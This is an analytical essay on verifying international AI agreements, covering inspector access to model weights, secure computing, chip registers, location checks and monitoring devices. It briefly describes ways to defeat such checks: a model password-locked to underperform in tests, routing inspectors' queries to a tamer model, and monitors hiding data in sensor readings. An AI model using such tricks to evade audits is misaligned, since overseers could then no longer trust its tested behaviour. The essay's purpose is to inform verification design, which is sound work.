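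Leonard cited UNSCOM's findings in arguing for inspections. UNSCOM had found that Iraq owned far more material for growing microbes than it could explain. The Iraqis claimed that somebody had added a zero to the order by mistake.

The dates also make it unlikely that the revelations had a strong influence. Washington had insisted since 1967 on keeping its nuclear weapons sites out of IAEA inspections, and it signed the Additional Protocol seven months before the revelations. Congress authorized refusals of chemical inspections in October 1998. In 1997, William Odom had warned the Senate about intelligence services recruiting inspectors. Mahley said he had raised the same objections to biological inspections since 1995. A few officials knew about the eavesdropping in Iraq well before the public, but the main American exemptions followed a policy decades older than the eavesdropping.

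A state that has spied through inspections may plausibly expect others to do the same. The Defense Intelligence Agency had sent the people who hid the NSA's receivers in Baghdad in 1998, so it knew what a visiting team could do. In 2016 its director, Stewart, gave the sharpest warning about Open Skies. But he was complaining about cameras that Russia had openly submitted for approval, not about hidden equipment, and there is no public sign that he was thinking of Iraq. If the Iraq experience influenced American counterintelligence officers, it most likely did so in classified advice.

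Other explanations account for more of what happened. Commercial secrecy was a major concern in the biological talks, although Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter, and it had little to do with Open Skies. Doubts about verification explain the biological decision better. Lacey said that three administrations in a row had considered the convention impossible to verify, and those doubts would have made the protocol unattractive even if every inspector had been honest. They do not explain why Washington kept negotiating until 2001 and then stopped, but a dislike of treaty constraints may. When reporters in Geneva asked Mahley whether the rejection was connected to the new administration's opposition to the Kyoto climate agreement and the ABM Treaty, he insisted that it was a judgment about one document. The administration did not object to every inspection agreement.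 A year later it sent the Senate the Additional Protocol, which allowed the United States to decide for itself where inspectors could go, and it eventually ratified that agreement.

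## Inspectors with access to AI model weights

In the biological weapons talks, American officials ruled out letting inspectors take samples, because anyone who left with a living organism could grow more of it. AI developers have a similar problem, because their most valuable property is often a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the file can run the model.

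No treaty yet entitles foreign inspectors to examine weights, but researchers have started to work out how inspectors might do so without taking a copy. Two long reports from 2025 cover most of the issues. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, draws on 18 interviews with specialists in fields such as computer security and international relations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, is based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that militaries and intelligence agencies would be using the AI systems under inspection. It cites Saddam Hussein's obstruction of UNSCOM to show how far a government may go to protect secrets that foreign powers could use against it.

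### What inspectors would check, and what each check exposes

Governments might agree on many rules for AI, such as requiring developers to test every powerful new model for its ability to help people make weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely, or forbidding training on certain biological data. Baker and colleagues point out that such rules pose much the same problem for inspectors, who must identify the models, data and code a developer used before they can test them.

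To check how a developer trained a model, inspectors would need the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the weights. They could then rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training and see whether they got roughly the declared result. A dishonest developer might fake a training record that passes this check, so inspectors would need further tests.

This check exposes the training data, which may include private information about individuals, and the code, which contains algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to build or train a model. Harack and colleagues think the code may be the most sensitive thing a developer would have to declare, because it reveals so many of the developer's discoveries.

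However, inspectors could not easily do without the code. A developer could write it so that the model performs poorly unless the user supplies a password. The model would then look harmless in ordinary tests, and inspectors might discover the password requirement only by examining the code and the data.

Inspectors need less access to check what a model can do. They can question it and study the answers without holding the weights. But their results would list the model's known weaknesses, such as tasks it fails and safeguards that do not work, and this list would help anyone who wanted to attack or misuse the model.

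Inspectors can also spy through their choice of questions. In an example from the Oxford report, inspectors test whether a model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. If it cannot, they learn of a possible weakness in the host's armed forces. Donald Mahley had a similar worry about declarations under the biological protocol.

Inspectors would also want to know whether the declared model is the one in use. They could take a random sample of the answers that the developer's computers have produced, run the same requests through the declared weights and compare the results. This is better than testing the developer's public product, because a dishonest developer might recognise the inspectors' questions and send them to a tamer model, or might be using an undeclared model privately. However, the sampling method exposes both the weights and the users' requests. Comparing the results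 is also technically difficult, because AI hardware does not always give exactly the same output twice.

### Why weights are harder to protect than a missile

The Soviet inspectors at Magna could not have left with a rocket motor, and the Americans would have noticed if one had disappeared. If a foreign officer had memorised details of a missile, his government's engineers would still have needed years of work to use them. Copying model weights, by contrast, leaves the original file in place, so nothing is missing afterwards, and the copy works as well as the original for anyone with enough computing power to run it.

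Harack and colleagues also note that it is extremely difficult to show convincingly that nobody has copied a piece of data, so inspectors would struggle to prove their innocence. The host therefore has to prevent copying in the first place, since it could not settle a suspected theft by searching the inspectors' luggage or asking for the file back.

Model weights lose much of their value once better models appear, so delay helps the developer. The Oxford report suggests that a developer might prefer to hand over evidence some time after the event. Inspectors would want the delay to be short, since a developer that was breaking the rules could continue during it.

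Inspectors would not be the only threat. The Oxford report, drawing on earlier RAND research, says that few institutions, if any, could withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. A foreign service could also try to recruit any of the people who worked on a model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people whom OpenAI listed as contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 whom Google DeepMind listed for Gemini.

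Ronald Lehman made the same kind of argument about chemical plants in 1997, when he asked what was already stopping a spy from going there. The argument has some force for AI models too, but an inspector might see weights, code and test results together, while many employees work on only one part of a model. A foreign government might also have a say in choosing the inspector.

### What a limit on outgoing data can protect

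The size of the weights gives the host an advantage. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. The file is then about one terabyte. If the only line out of the room can carry no more than 10 kilobytes a second, copying the file takes

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes per second = 100,000,000 seconds

or a little over three years. By then the model would probably be out of date, and the developer would have had three years to notice the traffic.

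The time needed to take the weights out depends heavily on the transfer limit and the size of the model. At one megabyte a second, someone could take the same file out in less than 12 days. A model of ten billion parameters would also take less than 12 days at the original 10 kilobytes a second. Compressing the weights would shorten the time further. The limit also has to cover every way out of the room, including storage devices in people's pockets.

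A developer also could not impose such a limit on its whole business. Ten kilobytes is about 1,700 English words, so the line could carry answers for only a few hundred people reading at once, while popular AI services have many millions of users. The limit suits a room where inspectors work with the weights, but the servers that answer the public need other protection.

A limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect short secrets. An inspector could send out a 10-kilobyte training recipe, three or four pages of text, in one second, and an inspector who understood the recipe might not need to send it at all. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical described the same danger to the Senate in 1997.

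The host could go further and let out only a yes-or-no verdict on each audit, which is one bit of information. If the inspectors did 300 audits a day and somebody used the verdicts as a code, sending the 10-kilobyte recipe would take about nine months, and sending the weights would take about 73 million years. This calculation assumes that nothing else about the verdicts, such as their timing, carries information. The developer would also notice, because a coded message would require many false findings of cheating.

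Three hundred audits would be enough to find fairly small violations. If one per cent of a developer's work broke the rules, the chance that 300 randomly chosen audits would all miss it is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the inspectors would catch at least one case about 95 per cent of the time, however large the developer's operation was. As with the random choice of rooms in a chemical plant, the developer must be unable to predict what the inspectors will pick, and the audit must recognise a violation when it meets one.

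Even a test that returns only yes or no can reveal some secrets. An inspector might write one that checks whether the developer's code uses a certain method, which may be exactly what a competitor wants to know. Harack and colleagues warn that a series of such tests could expose quite a lot about the code.

The developer would be able to read each test and refuse any that would reveal too much. But the inspectors may not want to show their tests, because a developer who has read them can write code that passes. The Oxford report expects the two sides to keep proposing alternatives and says it is unclear where this would end. It suggests registering a fingerprint of the code now and publishing the code a few years later, when competitors have probably caught up, though this would suit a company better than a military laboratory.

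### A secure computer at the developer's site

The closest equivalent to managed access would be a secure computer that lets inspectors examine a developer's files but not take them away. Baker and colleagues call a group of such computers a "trusted cluster", which could be at the developer's site or elsewhere. The inspectors would provide, secure and operate the chips. The developer, or someone it trusts, would control the surrounding room, restrict communications, supervise the work and check people as they leave.

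An audit might go as follows:

1. While training or running a model, the developer's computers produce cryptographic commitments. Each is a short string calculated from a file. It does not reveal the contents, but even a small change to the file would produce a different string.
2. The inspectors receive the strings and later choose which pieces of work to audit.
3. The developer delivers the relevant weights, data and code to the secure computer, which recalculates the strings to confirm that these are the original files.
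4. The computer reruns the work or tests the model, and then releases a verdict with a digital signature showing which machine produced it.
5. The developer checks that the message contains only the verdict before letting it out, and the two sides make sure that the computer's memory is wiped.

The arrangement resembles the information barrier in the Norwegian warhead exercise, for which Norway and Britain tried to build a device that both could trust. In a trusted cluster, by contrast, the inspectors rely on their own machine for accurate results and the developer relies on its own walls and guards to keep the secrets in, so neither has to trust the other's electronics completely. The inspectors still have to worry about tampering while their machine sits in the developer's building, and the developer has to be sure that the machine cannot transmit or store anything unnoticed.

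Inspectors can use the commitments to check that the developer has produced the same file it committed to earlier, but not that its commitments cover all its work. Similarly, tracking Torland's container in the Norwegian exercise could not show that a real bomb had gone into it. To find undeclared work, inspectors would also need to account for the chips.

Harack and colleagues would prefer to run the most sensitive checks in a neutral data centre, probably in a third country. Both sides would inspect the building and equipment, nothing would go in or out without the consent of both, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory in an emergency. This would protect the inspectors' secrets better than a room at the developer's site, but the developer would have to send its weights abroad. The United States might find that hard to accept, since its Senate insisted in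 1997 that chemical samples not leave the country.

### Confidential Computing

Some recent AI chips have a security feature called Confidential Computing, which could do part of the same job without a special room. The developer and the inspectors first agree on a program whose code both can read. The developer then supplies its weights and the inspectors supply their test questions, all encrypted so that only the agreed program on a particular chip can use them. The chip runs the program and signs the result, which both sides see without learning each other's secrets.

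Inspectors may need this protection as much as developers do. In *AI Verification*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Harack (2026) points out that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A developer who knew the questions in advance could also train a model to pass the test.

The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the American developer Anthropic have demonstrated a test of this kind, in which each party kept its own data private. Harack thinks the same approach could work at scale now for commercial models. The article is much more cautious about state secrets and says it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break today's systems.

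Baker and colleagues point out that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security device that had a high official certification. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related technology. Some flaws are in the hardware, so software updates cannot fix them. Inspectors must also trust the companies that designed and made the chip, which would be hard for a Chinese inspector examining an American model on an American chip.

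Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid much of this. They prove mathematically that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data, so an inspector could check the proof on any computer. The Oxford report describes them as potentially ideal, but in 2025 they took far too much computing to use on large models, and it was unclear how many of an inspector's questions they could be used to answer.

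### When a person has to look

Automatic tests can miss things that nobody thought to test for. Harack and colleagues therefore discuss human assessors, who could examine selected material in a sealed building and send out one bit for each judgment. Microsoft and Huawei offer some precedent, since they already let governments inspect source code in tightly controlled rooms.

Assessors cannot be made to forget what they have seen, so the Oxford report suggests banning them from working for any government or major AI company for several years after their service. At the extreme, they might live and work in isolation for years. The report considers this unworkable in most cases but possible in a crisis that could otherwise destroy an agreement. It also suggests giving assessors the most sensitive material early in their service and routine work later, so that the secrets are older by the time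 the assessors leave.

Such rules would protect a training recipe better than a limit on outgoing data. They would also make it hard to find good assessors, because the people who understand advanced AI code are the ones AI companies most want to hire. An international inspectorate might have to borrow assessors from governments or companies, as UNSCOM borrowed its missile experts.

An AI system could do some of the assessor's work instead. Baker and colleagues note that it could pursue an unexpected finding like a human auditor, and that the developer could have the system's memory wiped afterwards. They were unsure in 2025 when such systems would be capable and reliable enough. AI systems have since become much better at long software tasks. The developer would still need to know that the AI auditor was not looking for secrets on the inspectors' behalf, and the inspectors would need to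 know that the developer's files could not mislead it.

### What is ready and what still needs research

The table compares the methods by how ready they are and what each side would still have to take on trust.

| Method | Readiness | What the developer must trust | What the inspectors must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions put to a running model | In use | That testers will protect the results | That the model they test is the one in use |
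| Confidential Computing | Available on recent chips; probably adequate for commercial secrets but not against a determined major power | The chip's security and the agreed program | The chip's makers, and the developer's account of what it loaded |
| Secure computer at the developer's site | Needs building and testing; methods for detecting faked records need research | That the inspectors' machine cannot leak | That nobody has tampered with their machine |
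| Neutral data centre | Construction could begin, but no publicly known design is secure enough | The building's security and the host country | The same |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Impractical for large models in 2025 | The mathematics and software | That the proof covers the right model |
| Human assessors | Some precedent in source code reviews | The assessors' discretion | The assessors' honesty and skill |

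According to the reports, governments could not yet rely on the technical methods to enforce rules on how developers train and use AI. Harack and colleagues judged that such rules were not verifiable in 2025 but could become so after up to five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues gave no date. They wrote that a developer could probably get around the methods until researchers had made substantial progress, and that most of the problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

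Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less preparation, and Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available methods. But an interviewee can easily give away a short secret. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow agreed list, which might work with a disciplined engineer.

Both reports recommend combining several methods. The Oxford report gives an example in which a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of fooling one method and a 5 per cent chance of fooling another. If the methods are independent, the chance of fooling both is 1 per cent.

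Combining methods can also increase the risk to the developer. If each of two independent methods had a 5 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one would leak it is almost 10 per cent. The Oxford report says that a combination may harm security more than any single method, and expresses hope that techniques for keeping data private will reduce the problem. A strict limit on outgoing data should protect weights well enough to make combining methods worthwhile, but each extra method probably adds a real risk to algorithmic secrets.

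### What outsiders could see in 2026

Outsiders already examine American AI models, though usually with much less access than these proposals involve. Harack wrote in April 2026 that developers generally let evaluators ask a model questions and read its answers, but not see its training data, algorithms or weights. Harack argued that Confidential Computing would let developers safely give auditors deeper access. Whether algorithmic secrets stayed safe would still depend on which tests the auditors could run.

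The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, comes closest to being a foreign inspector. In 2026 it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in some cases with safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. A friendly government can learn a lot about an American model's abilities and weaknesses from tests like these, which require a running model but not a copy of the weights. It is less clear what the companies may remove from the institute's reports.

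Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without a developer's invitation, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through a model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, but a developer has less control over a regulator than over an evaluator it has invited.

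It is unclear whether American officials have raised espionage concerns about the British tests or the Commission's powers. They would have more reason to raise them about a request for an American developer's training code than about questions put to a running model, because the code contains algorithmic secrets that such questions would mostly not reveal.

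## Inspectors with access to AI chips and data centre records

Before inspectors can audit an AI model, they have to know which computers might have produced it. Several proposals therefore start with AI chips, which are expensive physical objects that only a few companies can make. Inspectors can count chips without seeing a developer's weights or code, so counting seems less intrusive in that respect. But it also reveals how much computing power a state has and where it keeps it, which an audit of one model would not.

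*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes dozens of possible verification methods. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI more capable than people. They assumed that the host government might be willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

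### Counting chips and watching what they do

The low-tech approach needs no new inventions. Each government declares its data centres and keeps a register of the AI chips in them. Inspectors visit, count the chips, check a random sample against the register and look for tampering. Between visits, cameras watch the racks and a joint guard at the exits makes sure no chips leave. MIRI's *Summary* of the report compares the visits to those under START and says they could begin almost immediately.

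Serial numbers are weak proof of a chip's identity, because a determined host could fake them. A secret key inside the chip, which the chip uses to sign messages, would be stronger proof. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would withstand an attack by a government with physical access to the chip.

A chip with a secure key could also help verify its own location. Servers in known places would send it a message and time the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip could seem more distant by delaying its reply, but not closer. Using several servers narrows down the area without giving an exact address, which a host may welcome. But if someone extracts the key, another machine can reply in the chip's place. Scher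 and Thiergart expected a reliable system to take two to four years.

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less traffic between them. Sensors on the power supply and the network might detect the difference, but a government could disguise training by running it perhaps 20 per cent more slowly.

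Inspectors could instead require the host to arrange its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Large training runs would then be impractical, and inspectors could confirm the arrangement with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. This is probably the best idea in the report from a counterintelligence point of view. But researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, and the limits might also interfere with permitted work on images and video.

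Alternatively, inspectors could read the code once, while recording the power use and network traffic of an approved job. Afterwards they would only compare new readings with the old ones. The host would have to let them read the code again whenever its software changed significantly.

### What a rival could work out

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests a data centre version of the itemised lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. The list would cover chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, and the inspectorate would keep it confidential. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

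A rival that obtained these lists could calculate the country's total declared computing power. The type and age of the chips would show which suppliers the country depended on. Serial numbers could be especially awkward for China, since American officials might use them to trace chips smuggled past US export controls. Details of cooling and network connections would help an attacker find the easiest way to disable a site.

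Daley points out that records of use over time reveal more than a single inventory. They could show how quickly a state can mobilise its computers, which sites support national security work and how often a developer runs experiments. Records of outages would show how reliable the whole system is. A data centre that suddenly became busy during a military crisis would attract attention even if observers did not know what it was computing.

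Some of what inspectors would see is visible without them. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, which is hard to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth of that size. A rival would therefore learn most from inspections about small sites and about what happens inside large ones.

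Daley's remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the information inspectors need from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unneeded information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole inspection system facing a hostile state. A host that doubts the filtering will hand over less data. The other side will then be less certain about compliance and ask for more access, which will make the host even more suspicious.

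### Estimating a training run

Even a very short record can reveal a lot. Suppose an inspector learns only that 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, ran at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days. An H100 has about that speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the chips performed

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about 100 times the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024. The inspector has seen no code or weights, but can tell their government that the host may have trained a model on this scale.

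The figure is an upper estimate, because the chips might have run many smaller jobs or spent the time answering users. Even if they worked on one model throughout, some operations may have been repeats. Developers often save memory by having chips recalculate results instead of storing them. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, the chips perform 1.5 times as many operations as the developer declares. At that ratio, the training run would come to about 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

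The estimate could also be too low if the inspector assumes the wrong chip speed. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an inspector who assumed 16-bit numbers could miss half of the operations.

Rounding the figures would not hide much. If the host disclosed only that utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent, the total would still lie between 2.3 × 10²⁶ and 3.9 × 10²⁶. Reporting less often would help more, because daily figures would show when the run started, broke down and finished. The host could reveal even less by having a device calculate the total and report only whether it had passed an agreed limit, but the two sides would then have to agree on who supplies the device.

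### A monitor in another country's data centre

The closest precedent for a monitoring device in a data centre is the UNSCOM camera network, in which American intelligence reportedly hid antennas. The device would offer similar cover for spying equipment because it would have a power supply, an outside connection and a reason to send data all day. It would also sit much closer to the host's secrets than most of the cameras in Iraq did.

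The damage a hidden function could do depends on what the monitoring device can reach. A camera might record what is on a screen, while a power meter would reveal less. The design that Scher and Thiergart find most promising for the near future places a small computer next to each AI chip to check the chip's memory. Both would sit in a sealed case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. This would make cheating difficult, but a host would have to worry that the small computer was copying its work and that someone abroad could trigger the chip's destruction.

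If the host supplied the monitors instead, the inspectors would distrust the readings, as with the information barrier in Norway. The proposed remedies are therefore meant to make one device acceptable to both sides.

Under joint design, experts from both countries would review the plans for a monitor together. A monitor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so it should be easier to check. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing one would take one to two years, and that mass-producing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. A joint review cannot guarantee that the factory builds the approved design.

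The host could examine each monitoring device before letting it in, as the Americans did with the instruments that foreign missile inspectors brought. But a device that stays for years will need repairs and software updates, and each is a new chance to add something. The host would want its own technicians to do this work, but the inspectors would not like that.

**Random dismantling.** The host would take apart a random sample of the delivered monitors. Suppose the supplier has altered ten monitors out of 1,000. If the host dismantles 50, it has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If it dismantles 250, the chance rises to about 94 per cent. But if the supplier altered only one monitor, it would still have a 75 per cent chance of escaping detection when 250 are dismantled, and one might be enough if it were installed in the right building. An alteration inside a chip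 would also be hard to spot.

**One-way links.** Some cables and connectors physically allow data to travel in only one direction. If a monitor could send but not receive, nobody could use the line to give it new instructions or tell it to shut down the host's chips. The host would still need to check the outgoing data. The monitor could sign its reports without encrypting them, so the host could read every message and the inspectors could tell whether anyone had changed it. A monitor rigged to spy could still hide a few bits in the last digits of a temperature reading. At 100 bytes a minute, a monitor could send a 10-kilobyte training recipe in less than two hours if it had access to one, while a one-terabyte file of weights would take about 19,000 years.

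Monitors that cannot read a chip's memory would avoid the worst of these problems, which makes limits on wiring look more attractive. However, inspectors would have less certainty.

### China's questions for Nvidia

China has already raised this fear about American hardware, even without a treaty. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. In April 2025 the US government banned it from selling China the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, but later reversed the ban. In May, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for export-restricted AI chips, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*.

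On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' proposals and, according to TRT World, said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already contained mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown.

Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors, kill switches or spyware. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on the company's blog, rejected such features on principle because hackers could use them too. Its main example was the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip backed by the National Security Agency that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and its existence weakened trust in the systems meant to use it. The post distinguished such features from monitoring software that customers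 can choose to use.

That December Nvidia announced such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and might show which country the chips are in. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that he remembered Nvidia's representatives privately answering "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The bill was then one of three on chip security that might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill.

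Foster's account does not show that the H20 contained a hidden tracker. A company may be able to add a function without having done so, and the Chinese regulator seems to have published no technical evidence. China also had commercial reasons to discourage its companies from relying on Nvidia. Still, Chinese officials will find it harder to believe Nvidia if its private statements differed from its industry's public ones.

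The dispute matters for inspections because the function that alarmed the Chinese regulator is nearly the same as the one Scher and Thiergart propose. American officials would probably react the same way to a Chinese monitor in Virginia. A treaty could make location reports more acceptable by having both sides agree on the function, examine the design and receive the same data. China would be much harder to persuade if the United States had already imposed tracking on exported chips to enforce its export controls.

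### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a full treaty text for MIRI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a three-hundredth of the run in the example above. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared data centre. Governments would update a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections every 90 days, and announce any transfer 14 days in advance.

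Several provisions resemble managed access:

- Governments should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computers. The purpose is to make it easier to verify what the chips are doing, but inspectors would probably also see less that does not concern them.
- Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a site where they are checking a training run.
- At sensitive sites, foreign inspectors may have less physical access, with more automated monitoring to make up for it.

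The draft does not require governments to separate AI data centres from military sites. Its commentary says that some military and intelligence data centres will probably fall under the agreement. It proposes lighter inspection for these sites but acknowledges that others might find this unfair. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore have an obvious reason to do it there. The commentary also notes that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but the draft's inspection articles set none.

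The United States and China would each run their own verification, building on their intelligence services. In the boldest provision, a joint technical body would give both of them everything it received, unfiltered, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results. This is nearly the opposite of Hans Blix's rule at UNMOVIC that intelligence should flow only to the inspectors. It makes sense between two powers that would not trust anyone else's summary, but Japan, India or France would have to send a complete inventory of their AI chips to two foreign intelligence communities and would get no comparable access in return.

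The registers would also have a military use. MIRI's draft allows members to sabotage or bomb AI hardware as a last resort if someone tries to build a superintelligence, and its commentary says that concentrated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". It lists the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 among its precedents. William Arkin reported that UNSCOM's files on particular buildings became the basis for target folders in that campaign. The draft would openly allow the registers to be used this way. That may deter cheating, but a government that fears attack for other reasons will hesitate to fill them in.

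### Is a data centre like a missile base?

Governments have accepted similar risks before, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. They also let foreign inspectors and equipment near secret objects. Baker, who later led the RAND report on verification, concluded that secrecy would be a manageable problem for AI agreements too, provided researchers first developed secure ways to inspect chips.

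The record of detection is also encouraging. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, although weaker earlier ones missed secret programmes, including Iraq's. The strong systems grew out of limited ones. START's inspections, for example, followed those of the INF Treaty. Baker recommends that AI inspections also start small.

The comparison works best for location. A large data centre is about as hard to hide from a satellite as a missile base, so declaring it reveals little. The comparison works less well for what happens inside, because a missile in its silo does one job, while the same chips may serve hospitals and an intelligence agency on the same day. The commercial stakes are also higher because AI, unlike nuclear warheads, is sold to the public. The argument therefore depends heavily on Baker's condition about secure methods, and in late 2025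 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chip mechanisms since early 2024.

### Who should do the inspecting?

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used an Uppsala University database to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47 per cent of the time, roughly ten times the rate for two-party treaties. They conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate, partly because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

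The database records what governments chose, but those choices may not have protected their secrets. It also shows that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as party-on-party inspectors did. An international body would therefore probably install more cameras and sensors, which would create a new risk because any of them could have hidden functions.

Staffing would be difficult too. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the inspectorate borrowed experts instead of hiring them, many would probably be American, and China would have good reason to fear espionage like that at UNSCOM. The United States would worry about inspectors whom Chinese intelligence had recruited or placed, as Edward O'Malley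 did about the OPCW.

For an agreement mainly between the United States and China, having each party inspect the other seems to address both fears better. Each side would know whom the inspectors worked for, could retaliate in kind if they abused their access, and would not have to trust an international body to keep out the other's spies. The two sides would not gain equally from every visit, but as with the INF Treaty, both might gain enough to make the inspections worthwhile.

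This arrangement is bad for other countries because most of them could not inspect the United States or China in return. They would be better off with an international inspectorate that employs its own staff, buys its own equipment and gives the two powers its conclusions instead of its files. The two powers might object that a country could hide a training run from such a body, but they could still look for one with their own satellites and intelligence and pass what they found to the inspectors.

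Under MIRI's draft, a challenge inspection requires the agreement of every member of the executive council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of itself, which would protect it well against spying but would also let it hide cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to make an accusation. The host would then need to be sure that the other government could not cause a false alarm, for instance through a monitor it had supplied.
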